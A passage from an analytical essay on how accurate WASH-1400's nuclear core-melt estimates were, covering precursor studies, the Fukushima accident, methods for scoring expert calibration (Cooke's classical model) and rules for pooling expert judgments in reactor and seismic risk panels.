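Minarick and Kukielka combined such figures for all the precursors, including Three Mile Island, which they counted as an event that had led to severe core damage. They estimated the frequency of severe core damage at between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year, 34 to 90 times the WASH-1400 estimate for core melts.

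The precursors also offer a better test of the ranking than one accident. In the list of significant events attached to Minogue's memo, the top eight all belong to sequences that begin with a loss of feedwater, which is a kind of transient. About 38 percent of the significant precursors involved human error. The test is not fully independent, because the analysts scored each event with trees similar to those in WASH-1400. But the pumps and valves really did fail, mostly where the team had told regulators to look. The main exception is the Browns Ferry fire, which came second on the list. The WASH-1400 team had judged qualitatively that fires mattered little. After Browns Ferry, it estimated that fires would add about 20 percent to the frequency of core melts, and it left its conclusion unchanged.

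The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry had founded after Three Mile Island, replied within months that the frequency was about 30 times too high. According to Minogue's memo, INPO reached its lower figure by counting reactor-years up to 1982 but no precursors after 1979, and by giving credit for improvements that plants had made since the accident. INPO also argued that the event trees did not match the equipment at real plants, that some of the events were irrelevant, and that the analysts had underrated operators' ability to improvise.

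The complaints about trees, irrelevant events and operators are fair objections to the 1982 estimate. Giving credit for later improvements may well produce a better estimate of the risk in 1982, but it can't show that WASH-1400 was right about the plants of 1975, because the improvements were a response to an accident at one of those plants. Adding three years of operation without looking for precursors in those years also automatically lowers the estimated rate.

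| Estimate | Severe core damage or core melt |
|---|---|
| WASH-1400, central figure | 1 in 20,000 |
| WASH-1400, top of the range | 1 in 4,000 |
| Minarick and Kukielka, 1969–1979 | 1 in 590 to 1 in 220 |
| The same after peer review | 1 in 770 to 1 in 290 |
| INPO's reply (a thirtieth of the 1982 figure) | 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 6,700 |
| Average of PRAs published by early 1983 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Precursors of 1980–1981, preliminary | 1 in 4,000 |

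INPO's figure lies within WASH-1400's range, and the average of the newer PRAs lies just outside it. So other analysts who applied the WASH-1400 team's method to other plants typically got a result about six times higher than the team's. Minogue thought that the PRA average and the precursor estimate were "not inconsistent" if Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and a third serious event, at the Rancho Seco plant in California, were excluded. That is true, but those events are the only melt and the two nearest misses, and the estimate is meant to show how often melts happen. Excluding them makes sense only for estimating future risk, and only if one believes that the repairs worked.

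William Cottrell, whose centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory produced the 1982 study, acknowledged that its total estimate was very uncertain. The Three Mile Island accident accounted for about half of the total. In his preface, Cottrell asked whether anyone could say if, in early 1979, such an accident was to be expected once every four years or once every hundred. For a fleet of about 70 reactors, those rates are equivalent to 1 in 280 and 1 in 7,000 per reactor-year. He thought the estimate might be two or three times too low, or too high by a factor of 10 or even 100. Dividing it by 100 would give the WASH-1400 figure.

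The follow-up study, *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents: 1980-1981*, describes another 58 events. Minogue cautiously took the preliminary result as a sign that the risk had fallen, though only eight of the events in the draft were serious enough to compare with the earlier list.

### Melted cores around the world

The worldwide record is larger. By March 2011, power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At WASH-1400's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of melts over that period was 0.7. Most lists include five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011.

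Five cores in 14,500 reactor-years is a rate of 1 in 2,900 per reactor-year. But the three reactors at Fukushima stood side by side and failed from the same cause, so an analyst may prefer to count them as one accident. That makes three accidents in total, or 1 in 4,800. If accidents occurred independently at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more in 14,500 reactor-years would have been about 4 percent.

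People also dispute whether Chernobyl should count as one of the accidents. The LessWrong post suggested that if Chernobyl had the same cause as Three Mile Island, the earlier accident was unlikely to be a fluke. Readers replied that the causes had nothing in common. Chernobyl was a Soviet design with no containment building, and its operators were running an experiment on it. WASH-1400 covered only light-water reactors, so the different design is a good reason to leave Chernobyl out of the test, but then the reactor-years of other designs should be left out too. If light-water reactors account for three quarters of the total, there were two accidents in about 10,900 reactor-years, or 1 in 5,400, so these exclusions change the rate little.

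Some fuel also melted in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, and in two French gas-cooled reactors at Saint-Laurent in 1969 and 1980. A stricter count would include these three accidents, bringing the total to eight, or 1 in 1,800. However, they were small and happened in other types of reactor, whereas WASH-1400 estimated the chance of a whole core melting.

Most of these counts put the rate at four to seven times the central estimate, close to the top of the team's range or a little above it. The average from the PRAs of the early 1980s, 1 in 3,300, fits better, since it implies about four melts worldwide by 2011. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the analysts had studied American plants and the world's reactors differ in design, age and regulation. But the precursor studies, the later PRAs and the US record point in the same direction, so the central estimate of 1 in 20,000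 was probably too low for the plants of its time, by more than a factor of two or three.

### The ranges on the failure rates

WASH-1400's inputs were more accurate than its overall estimate. Many of the rates that Minarick and Kukielka derived from plant reports, both for safety system failures and for the events that start accidents, were within a factor of 10 of the WASH-1400 medians, which they called reasonable agreement. A factor of 10 is a loose standard for a calculation that multiplies several inputs together. If three inputs are each three times too low, the product is 27 times too low, though errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The plant data were also limited, and their estimate for the failure of backup feedwater systems was based on eight events.

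If WASH-1400's 90 percent ranges were well calibrated, about 90 percent of the true values should fall inside them. By the early 1980s, several PRA teams had decided that the ranges were too narrow, because experts tend to be overconfident, and had begun to widen them. They usually did this by treating WASH-1400's 5th and 95th percentiles as the 20th and 80th.

The pump in the earlier example had a median failure probability of 0.001 and a 90 percent range of a factor of 10 each way. The usual correction assumes that such a range contains the true value only 60 percent of the time, so a proper 90 percent range would extend a factor of about 90 each way, from about 0.00001 to 0.09. With a range that wide, the expert's judgement gives very little information about the pump.

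Martz argued in *On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses* (1984) that this widening generally went much too far. He proposed a statistical model that estimates from the data how much experts really differ, and compared its curves with the widened ones. In one case the widened curve was more than 100 times broader than his. In another, the most he could justify was treating the stated 5th percentile as the 12th. For the pump, the original range would then hold about 76 percent of true values, and a range that held 90 percent would extend a factor of 25 each way. The experts would then have been overconfident, but much less so than people usually are when they give ranges for things they know little about. Apostolakis also addressed the practice in *The Broadening of Failure Rate Distributions in Risk Analysis: How Good Are the Experts?* (1985).

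Failure rates for pumps and valves are easier to estimate because engineers see these parts fail. If those rates were roughly right and the total was too low, the error must lie largely in how the analysis modeled the parts in combination. Minogue likewise attributed the significant differences between PRA predictions and experience to common-cause failures and to subtle interactions between systems that analysts could not yet model, along with the method's other uncertainties.

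### Tidal waves

The most awkward objection in the LessWrong post is that WASH-1400 contained so many small predictions that, after any accident, someone could search the study and find a passage that seemed to predict what happened. By the post's count, the study ran to 21 volumes. The post gives the example of the tsunami that struck Fukushima, since the study mentions tidal waves.

We can deal with this by asking how much emphasis a prediction received before the event. Small leaks, transients and human error were at the top of the team's results in 1975, and Lewis's panel singled them out in 1978, so they weren't chosen to fit the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. WASH-1400 gave tidal waves only three sentences, under "Other external causes". It said that coastal plants had to be designed for the largest waves and water levels "that can be expected", and it assessed the risk as negligible.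 The team misjudged the risk from the kind of event that later destroyed three reactors at Fukushima.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the grid, and the plant's emergency generators started. Less than an hour later, a wave about 14 metres high flooded the generators and switchgear. The site was designed for waves of less than 6 metres. Without power for days, the operators could not keep the cores cool.

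Much of this was in WASH-1400's trees. The team had analysed the loss of both outside power and a plant's own generators. It had also found that failure to remove heat after a shutdown was a leading cause of core melts in boiling-water reactors, the type used at Fukushima. But it was wrong about how such a failure might come about. For the pressurised-water reactor, it estimated an 80 percent chance of restoring outside power within about an hour, based on ordinary grid failures, which do not wreck the plant at the same time.

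The reasoning about waves was also circular. Designers must allow for the worst sea they expect, and WASH-1400 took this rule as grounds that the sea could not cause an accident. That conclusion was only as reliable as the designers' estimate of the worst sea. For rivers, the report could at least cite the Monticello plant on the Mississippi, where the design flood was nearly eight times the largest flow on record. It gave no comparable figure for the coast.

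For earthquakes, the team did produce an estimate, about $10^{-7}$ core melts per reactor-year. It assumed that a moderate earthquake would disable any one safety system with probability 0.001. For the probability that two systems would both fail, it took the geometric mean of two extremes, as it had with the control rods. This shortcut mattered little here because, according to the study, even complete dependence would raise the total for plants on firm ground to only about $3 \times 10^{-7}$. The estimate was low mostly because the team assumed that strong earthquakes were rare and that the plants were strong.

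Fukushima does not refute WASH-1400's estimate, which was calculated for the United States, because Japan's coast is more exposed than most American sites. But it does test whether the list of scenarios was complete. WASH-1400 calculated the risk of a single reactor and multiplied by 100 to get the risk of the fleet, which left out accidents that damage several reactors at once. That omission was more basic than misjudging the height of a wave. At Fukushima, one tsunami disabled the cooling of three operating reactors within minutes, and all three cores melted.

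## Measuring whether experts are calibrated

Five reactor cores have melted, but the world's reactors still haven't operated long enough to show exactly how far off WASH-1400's estimate was. Anyone who commissions an elicitation today needs to know much sooner whether to believe the experts.

Agreement among experts does not show that their estimates are accurate. *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992), a literature review written for the NRC, describes a European exercise in which eight teams estimated how likely the same backup feedwater system was to fail. At first, the highest estimate was 25 times the lowest. Once the teams all used the same fault tree and the same data, their estimates were almost identical. But nobody knew the true value, so all eight could have agreed on a wrong number. Analysts could detect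 such an error only by asking calibration questions, which have answers they can check.

### Ranges checked against the answers

Much of the early research tested students on almanac questions. They gave ranges that should have missed the answer 2 percent of the time but commonly missed it 30 to 50 percent of the time. Winkler and colleagues found far fewer studies of experts answering questions in their own fields, and those studies gave mixed results.

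Engineers were often overconfident. Seven of them predicted how much more fill a highway embankment north of Boston could take before it failed. They had test drillings and measurements from the site, but four gave ranges that missed the answer, 18.7 feet. In a study of space systems, the true value fell outside the experts' 90 percent ranges in 35 of 80 cases, when well-calibrated ranges would have missed about 8. Physicists were also overconfident, and for decades published error bars that were too narrow on their measurements of the speed of light.

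The study closest to WASH-1400 compared experts' estimates of repair times at nuclear plants with the plants' records. In 11 of 12 cases, the experts' average was within a factor of four of the recorded average. But the experts underestimated how much repair times varied between plants and components.

Weather forecasters, who get prompt feedback, have the best record. In 17,514 forecasts made in Chicago, it rained about as often as the stated probabilities implied. But when a researcher asked forecasters for less familiar estimates, such as the average temperature four or five days ahead, they did about as badly as the students did on almanac questions.

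Doctors in intensive care were well calibrated about which patients would survive. But nine physicians who examined 1,531 patients for pneumonia gave far too high a probability that patients had it, perhaps because missing a case is worse than a false alarm. In a Swedish study, 72 people forecast share prices by assigning probabilities to five classes of price change. Bank employees did worst, and 69 of the 72 participants would have scored better by giving every class the same probability.

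Winkler and colleagues concluded that experts can give excellent probabilities, but that expertise alone doesn't guarantee them. Practice and feedback seem to matter most. A person's profession is therefore a poor guide to their calibration, so it makes sense to test each expert individually.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke developed the best-known test, the classical model, at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. In it, analysts mix calibration questions with the questions they care about. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example from a study of food-borne illness. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The analysts didn't expect anyone to know that figure, but a good expert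 should be able to estimate it roughly and judge how uncertain the estimate is.

For each question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, about 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values will fall in the four bins over many questions. Call these expected shares $p_1$ to $p_4$, and the shares that actually occur $s_1$ to $s_4$. The relative information measures how far apart the two sets are:

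$$I(s,p) = \sum_{l=1}^{4} s_l \ln\frac{s_l}{p_l}.$$

It is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. (An empty bin adds nothing to the sum.) The calibration score, in the form that Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out for $N$ questions, is a p-value from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom:

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\,I(s,p)\right).$$

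This is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, assuming the questions are independent.

Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions.

| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | $2N\,I$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert A | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30.0 | 0.0000014 |
| Expert B | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.97 |

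For expert A, the statistic is

$$40 \times \left(2 \times 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.05} + 2 \times 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.45}\right) \approx 30.0.$$

Twelve of the 20 true values fell outside expert A's 90 percent ranges, when about two should have. A calibrated expert would do this badly by chance about once in 700,000 tries. A's ranges were far too narrow, but A had no tendency to guess high or low, since ten of the values were above the medians and ten below. Expert B missed two, as a calibrated expert should, and the split of 8 and 10 around B's medians is well within chance.

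B could have got this score even if all of B's medians were far from the truth, as long as the ranges were wide enough to contain the answers. The classical model therefore needs a second score.

### Rewarding narrow ranges

The second score is informativeness. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, defines it as the average, over the questions, of the relative information between the expert's distribution $f_i$ and a vague background distribution $g_i$:

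$$\mathrm{Inf} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\int f_i(x)\,\ln\frac{f_i(x)}{g_i(x)}\,dx.$$

The background distribution is usually uniform over an interval that covers every expert's percentiles and the true value, extended by 10 percent of its length at each end. For quantities that range over many orders of magnitude, analysts make it uniform on a logarithmic scale. The expert's own distribution puts 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the probability in the four bins, spread evenly within each bin.

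Take a question whose answer is a percentage, with a background that is uniform from 0 to 100. An expert who gives 5, 50 and 95 has added nothing to the background and scores zero. An expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores

$$2 \times 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.4} + 2 \times 0.45 \ln\frac{0.45}{0.1} \approx 1.15.$$

So halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score, whether or not the range contains the answer.

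An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cutoff $\alpha$:

$$w = C \times \mathrm{Inf} \ \text{ if } C \ge \alpha, \qquad w = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The analysts scale the weights to add up to one and use them to average the experts' distributions. Suppose expert A, with the narrow ranges, has an informativeness of 1.8 and expert B has 0.6. Multiplying these by the calibration scores gives 0.0000024 for A and 0.58 for B, so even without a cutoff A would get only about four millionths of the total weight. As Cooke intended, experts can't make up for poor calibration by giving very narrow ranges, because informativeness scores in a panel typically vary by less than a factor of 3, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude.

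The cutoff encourages honesty because, with it in place, experts get the highest expected score in the long run only if they state what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine how high the cutoff should be. Some analysts use 0.05 or 0.01. Others try different levels and keep the one that gives the combined distribution the best score on the calibration questions, which often leaves one or two experts with all the weight.

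### What the studies found

Experts like B are in the minority. Hanea and Nane plotted the calibration scores of 322 experts from studies done before 2006, and 73 percent were below 0.05. The 49 later studies that Cooke and colleagues examined had more money and better designs, but about three quarters of their 530 experts still scored below 0.05.

Most panels contain at least one well-calibrated expert. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 professional studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts. The best expert passed the 5 percent test in 26 of them. The best expert's calibration score was typically almost a million times the worst expert's.

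In 32 of the 33 studies, weighting experts by performance gave a higher product of calibration and informativeness than weighting them equally. This is weak evidence for performance weighting, because the analysts scored the combinations on the same questions they had used to set the weights.

A fairer test is cross-validation, in which analysts set the weights on some of the calibration questions and score the result on the others. Colson and Cooke did this for every possible split that used 80 percent of the questions to set the weights. With ten questions, there are 45 such splits, each leaving two questions for the test. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of doing better in that many would be about 0.001. But the typical advantage fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4 under cross-validation. In the larger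 set of 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42.

The advantage of performance weighting came entirely from narrower distributions. On the held-back questions in the 49 studies, the performance-weighted combinations had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a good trade-off, because a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5 and the distributions were substantially more informative. The trade-off is less attractive when estimating the risk of a rare disaster, because a range that is too narrow is usually more dangerous than one that is too wide.

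Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck, such as tiredness or an unfortunate choice of questions. For each panel, they randomly reassigned the answers to each question among imaginary experts, and repeated this 1,000 times. If some experts are consistently better than others, shuffling mixes their answers with those of worse experts, so the real panel should differ from the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than those of 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. They estimated that luck could explain the differences in only about a fifth of the panels.

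This is good evidence that some experts are reliably better calibrated than others. Cooke and colleagues argue that it also refutes the case for equal weights. That doesn't follow, because experts can differ even when there are too few calibration questions to show reliably who is better.

By 2022, Cooke had extended the data to 58 studies and 615 experts. Performance weights beat equal weights in 53 of the studies when scored on the same questions used to set them. But no weights can correct for a panel whose members nearly all miss in the same way. In one of the 53, a five-expert study listed as "Spain", the calibration score was about 1 in 80,000 with equal weights and about 1 in 28,000 with performance weights. The product of the calibration and information scores was nine times higher with performance weights, but neither combination was usable.

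### Ten questions and a disputed test

Most studies use only around ten calibration questions. An expert whose 90 percent ranges miss four answers out of ten, two on each side, gets a calibration score of 0.10 and passes the usual test, but the same miss rate over 20 questions gives a score of 0.006, which fails. The chi-squared formula is also an approximation meant for large samples, and Hanea and Nane show that it fits badly with ten questions.

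They also describe two experts who gave identical ranges on ten questions and differed only in that one got four medians exactly right. That expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the formula counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it. If the two were equally informative, the expert with the better guesses would get less than half the other's weight. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between scores above 0.05, and recommend at least 15 questions. Cooke defends using ten because it avoids overburdening the experts, and because the differences within a panel are usually large enough for a coarse test to find. This justifies excluding the worst experts much better than it justifies giving one good expert twice the weight of another.

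Researchers have argued over cross-validation since 2008, when Robert Clemen first tested the classical model on questions that had not been used to set the weights. According to Colson and Cooke, Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng then applied the same method to larger samples and found a significant advantage with 28 studies but not with 40.

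Cooke's reply is that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and he illustrates it with a coin. One expert says the probability of heads is 0.8 and another says 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the combined forecast is 0.5. Now leave out one of the tails. The remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined probability of heads becomes

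$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

The analyst then tests this forecast on the missing tail, to which it gives a probability of only 0.32. When a head is missing instead, the forecast gives it the same low probability. Over ten tosses, the likelihood is $(0.32/0.5)^{10}$, or about 1 percent, of what the forecast of 0.5 would get.

The bias is real, but the example also shows a drawback of performance weights. A single toss shifted the weights towards one expert and made the forecast worse. If ten new tosses came up five heads and five tails, the likelihood of the 0.68 forecast would be about half that of the 0.5 forecast.

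Colson and Cooke's result depends somewhat on how they split the questions. When they used 80 percent of the questions to set the weights, performance weights won 26 times out of 33, but when they used 20 percent, performance weights won only 19 times. The average over all the split sizes is 23 wins, which would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time. So performance weights probably have a modest advantage on the questions that analysts can check. Most of these evaluations come from Cooke, who invented the method, and his co-authors, so more evaluations from people with no stake in it would be useful.

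### From calibration questions to accidents

Analysts need experts for questions whose answers they can't check, so they have to assume that someone who is well calibrated on beef samples will also be well calibrated on those questions. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) summarises a dispute over this assumption. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that calibration questions mainly test skill at expressing uncertainty, so someone who is good with probabilities but knows little about the subject can outscore an overconfident specialist. That person may have nothing useful to contribute on the questions analysts need answered. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to think it disappears when the questions change.

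Cooke's reply is reasonable when the calibration questions are similar to the target questions. Hanea and Nane recommend asking both in exactly the same format and on the same subject. For a forecast of how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030, they suggest calibration questions about recent years, asked just before the official figures are published. A close match is not always possible. In a study of a parasite in an oyster species it had not infected before, the analysts had to ask about other pairings of parasite and oyster.

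An expert may be good at giving a range for a measurable quantity and bad at judging how likely two safety systems are to fail together. Hanea and Nane cite two studies that found a negative relationship between experts' skill at estimating single quantities and their skill at estimating how quantities depend on each other. If that result holds generally, good scores on ordinary calibration questions don't help in choosing experts to estimate common-cause failures.

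Rae and Alexander ask the more basic question of whether anyone is an expert on the risk of major accidents. They consider three advantages an expert might have over a layperson: information that others lack, an understanding of what causes what, and a general talent for forecasting.

Rae and Alexander doubt that inside information helps experts much, because there are too few past accidents to learn from, and those that have happened may not resemble the next one. Insurance underwriters were only marginally better than laypeople at judging some of the death risks they dealt with at work. When the answer isn't yet known, even that advantage tends to disappear, and experts give narrower ranges than laypeople without being more accurate. Experience doesn't correct this without feedback, and some safety standards set target failure rates so low that nobody could ever demonstrate that a system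 meets them. Rae and Alexander think an expert who says a system meets such a target is endorsing its design and the care that went into it, even if the expert expresses this as a probability.

Forecasting tournaments have shown that general forecasting talent exists. But the questions in the best-known tournament were mostly about politics and current events, and Rae and Alexander could not rule out that the winners won because they knew more about the news.

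Finally, they think experts may deserve special weight for their understanding of causes, but only where the mechanism is local and well understood. An engineer who knows the load on a beam and the strength of its steel can predict whether it will hold. Experts' advantage is greatest when a few physical laws from one field determine the outcome, and smallest when it is unclear what the analysis should include.

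WASH-1400 fits this pattern fairly well, since it was more accurate on single components than on whole accidents. Rae and Alexander's own example is climate change, where predicting how much a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will warm the planet is a very different task from predicting how governments will respond.

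## Combining experts who disagree

Suppose three experts estimate how often a certain reactor pipe will break, and answer $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$ per reactor-year. An analyst who wants to put the pipe into an event tree needs a single figure or distribution, and can get it by pooling the three answers or by having the experts discuss them. In a discussion, the experts work towards a distribution they all share, or one they accept as a fair picture of opinion in their field. Many elicitations use both methods.

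### Two kinds of average

The simplest pooling rule is the arithmetic mean:

$$\frac{10^{-6} + 10^{-5} + 10^{-3}}{3} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-4}.$$

The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is

$$\left(10^{-6} \times 10^{-5} \times 10^{-3}\right)^{1/3} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{-5}.$$

The arithmetic mean of the three experts' answers is about 16 times the geometric mean. In a fleet of 100 such reactors, the arithmetic mean implies a break every 30 years and the geometric mean one every 460 years.

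The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the experts is right and each is equally likely to be. Lewis's panel endorsed the same formula for weighting rival models by the probability that each is true. With three experts, an estimate of $10^{-3}$ has a one-in-three chance of being right, so it contributes $3.3 \times 10^{-4}$ to the mean, however low the other two estimates are.

The geometric mean makes sense if all three experts are estimating the same quantity and each is off by an independent factor, as likely to be too high as too low. The errors then tend to cancel. These assumptions are plausible for pumps, which every engineer has seen fail. They are less plausible when the experts disagree about a mechanism, such as whether a certain kind of cracking happens at all. The true frequency is then either high or low, and the geometric mean matches neither theory.

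The geometric mean is also less sensitive than the arithmetic mean to very high estimates and more sensitive to very low ones, as with WASH-1400's control rods. If the highest estimate rises tenfold, the arithmetic mean rises almost tenfold, while the geometric mean only doubles. If one expert answers zero, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the other experts answer.

The NRC's 2024 guidance reports research by Stephen Hora, who found that geometric pooling performs best when experts are independent and well calibrated. It performs worse relative to equal-weight averaging as the experts' errors become more alike or their calibration gets worse. Equal-weight averaging came last of five methods in another simulation, but that simulation assumed two well-calibrated experts. Since about three quarters of the experts in Cooke's studies failed the usual calibration test, and specialists in one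 field mostly read the same papers, the arithmetic mean looks like the safer default for rare accidents. An analyst who weights experts by performance still has to decide what to average.

In some cases neither mean is right. Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, gives an example that starts from an even chance of rain. Two forecasters each say 55 percent. If their evidence is independent, the two forecasts reinforce each other, and the combined probability is

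$$\frac{0.55^2}{0.55^2 + 0.45^2} \approx 0.60.$$

If ten forecasters start from even odds and each arrives at a probability of 0.55 using independent evidence, combining their evidence gives a probability of nearly 0.9. If all ten looked at the same weather map, the answer is still 0.55. The analyst therefore needs to know how much the experts' evidence overlaps, and can't work that out from their probabilities alone.

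When experts give whole distributions, the analyst must also choose whether to average their probabilities or their percentiles. If one expert gives a 90 percent range from 1 to 3 and another gives 7 to 9, averaging their probabilities produces a distribution with two humps, one around 2 and one around 8. Averaging their percentiles produces a single range from 4 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. A reader who sees only that range can't tell that the experts disagreed. Some research still favours averaging percentiles, because averaged probabilities can be too spread out.

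### Panels for severe accidents

NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 successor to WASH-1400, covered five plants, including the two that Rasmussen's team had studied. According to the NRC's *Analysis of core damage frequency from internal events*, fault trees, event trees, statistics and computer simulation could not settle every issue that mattered to the risk. Panels of experts from across the nuclear risk profession judged the most important remaining issues. The project's own staff served as the panel for other issues, which was cheaper but meant that the people building the model also supplied some of its inputs.

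Hora and Iman (1989), who described the method, list two principles that answer complaints about earlier work: organisers should choose experts to promote diversity of opinion, and should use the best available elicitation techniques, including training against bias. The first addresses the complaint by Lewis's panel that the specialists who advised WASH-1400 on health effects held too narrow a range of views.

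The panels judged things such as how often equipment would fail, whether operators could recover, how an accident would progress and how much radioactivity would escape. One question was how far the pressure inside the containment of the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee would rise when molten fuel broke through the reactor vessel, which no one could test at full scale. After training and a briefing, the experts did their own analyses, then presented and discussed them. Each expert then gave a probability distribution in a separate interview. The analysts averaged the distributions with equal weights, so a panel that split into two camps produced a wide combined distribution.

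This let the analysts carry the experts' uncertainty into the final risk figures. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* presents the comprehensive uncertainty analysis as an advance on the 1975 study, which lacked one. Reporting the uncertainty was more honest, but the accuracy of the distributions is hard to check because most of the questions concerned accidents that have never happened at those plants.

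### The fifth ground-motion expert

Estimates of earthquake risk caused a more awkward dispute. Large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that seismologists disagree about where and why they occur, yet a plant's designers need to know how often the ground at their site will shake hard. In the late 1980s, two projects used panels of experts to estimate this. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) ran a study for the industry. Livermore's mean frequencies of strong shaking were often around ten times EPRI's for the same sites, although the medians were much closer.

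A mean far above the median usually means that a few high estimates are pulling it up. Livermore used five ground-motion experts to judge how shaking weakens with distance from an earthquake. *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991*, part of a US Department of Energy standard, records that Livermore had recognised that the fifth expert's model could dominate the upper end of the results, especially at sites on rock. Critics questioned how the expert had derived a model for the eastern states from western data. Analysts began to calculate the hazard both with and without that expert.

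One expert can largely determine the arithmetic mean. If four experts estimate $10^{-5}$ and a fifth estimates $10^{-3}$, the mean is $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$, and 96 percent of it comes from the fifth expert. The median is still $10^{-5}$.

The EPRI and Livermore studies shared some experts and many of their inputs, and differed mainly in how they handled uncertainty about which model was correct. Their disagreement doesn't show that EPRI was right and Livermore had one bad expert. The working group thought EPRI might have understated the uncertainty about how shaking weakens with distance, and had less confidence in EPRI's results below about the 15th percentile and above about the 85th. It advised using the curves for comparisons and not relying on the absolute numbers.

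### Evaluators and advocates

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then jointly sponsored a seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to resolve the problems with the method. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) summarises the committee's work. Its main conclusion was that differences between studies commonly came from how the studies were run rather than from the science. In the earlier studies, experts had met too little, nobody was clearly responsible for the combined result, and sponsors had fixed the pooling rule in advance. Some experts had also been unsure whether to defend their own model or judge everybody's.

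SSHAC separated the jobs of proponent, evaluator and integrator. A proponent argues for a particular model. An evaluator weighs all the models and data, including the proponents', and gives a distribution. An integrator, in practice a team of two or three people, builds the combined distribution and has to defend it. Panel members serve as evaluators, and proponents come in to present their models and debate with the panel. In one technique, "active listening", people count as having understood an argument only when they can explain it back to the person who made it, whether or not they agree.

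Each panel member first gives their own distribution and then estimates how opinion is distributed across the informed scientific community. SSHAC wanted agreement on the community's distribution because it thought that people who disagree about earthquakes may never settle on one model or number, but can often agree on how their field is divided.

SSHAC did not prescribe a formula for combining the experts' judgments. It considered equal weights fair if the experts are equally informed and credible, and are either independent or about equally dependent on one another. Seismologists with similar training are not independent, so the committee tried to make them equally dependent by giving them all the same data and having them work through one another's reasoning.

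It also suggested a way to handle outliers. In one earlier study, an expert had given a probability of 1 to future earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, throughout the north-eastern United States. On a panel of five, a view like that gets a fifth of the weight if all experts count equally. But if the panel agrees that only one seismologist in a hundred would hold it, the integrators can give it a weight of one hundredth instead. In the numerical example above, that would cut the mean from $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$ to $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$.

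This turns a head count into a probability, but the share of experts who hold a view is a poor guide to whether it is true. SSHAC guards against this by defining an outlier as an expert who holds an extreme view and cannot support it with data or reasoning that the other experts find solid. A lone expert with good evidence should therefore keep their weight. However, that evidence is judged by colleagues who already disagree with the expert. If experts across a field share a mistaken assumption, the process would produce a well-documented distribution around the wrong value.

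SSHAC defined four levels of study so that a small question would not have to cost as much to study as a large one. The NRC's 2024 guidance describes them roughly as follows.

| Level | People | Face-to-face workshops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small team of integrators | Limited interaction |
| 2 | The same, consulting outside specialists and proponents | None to two |
| 3 | Larger team of integrators under a lead | At least three |
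| 4 | Panel of evaluators and a separate facilitating team | At least three, for all participants |

US rules require the owner of a new nuclear plant to address uncertainty in the earthquake it is designed to survive, and the NRC published SSHAC's report in 1997 as guidance on how to do so. Level 3 studies now cover every operating plant in the country, which is evidence that regulators and owners find the process workable. This doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because checking an estimate of once-in-10,000-years shaking would take far longer than any plant will run.

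### Pipe breaks and the geometric mean

In the early 2000s the NRC faced a problem like the three-expert example at the start. It was considering a change to its emergency cooling rules and needed to know how often pipes of different sizes would break, but there had been few small breaks and no large ones. So it convened a panel of twelve experts, which resulted in the report NUREG-1829.

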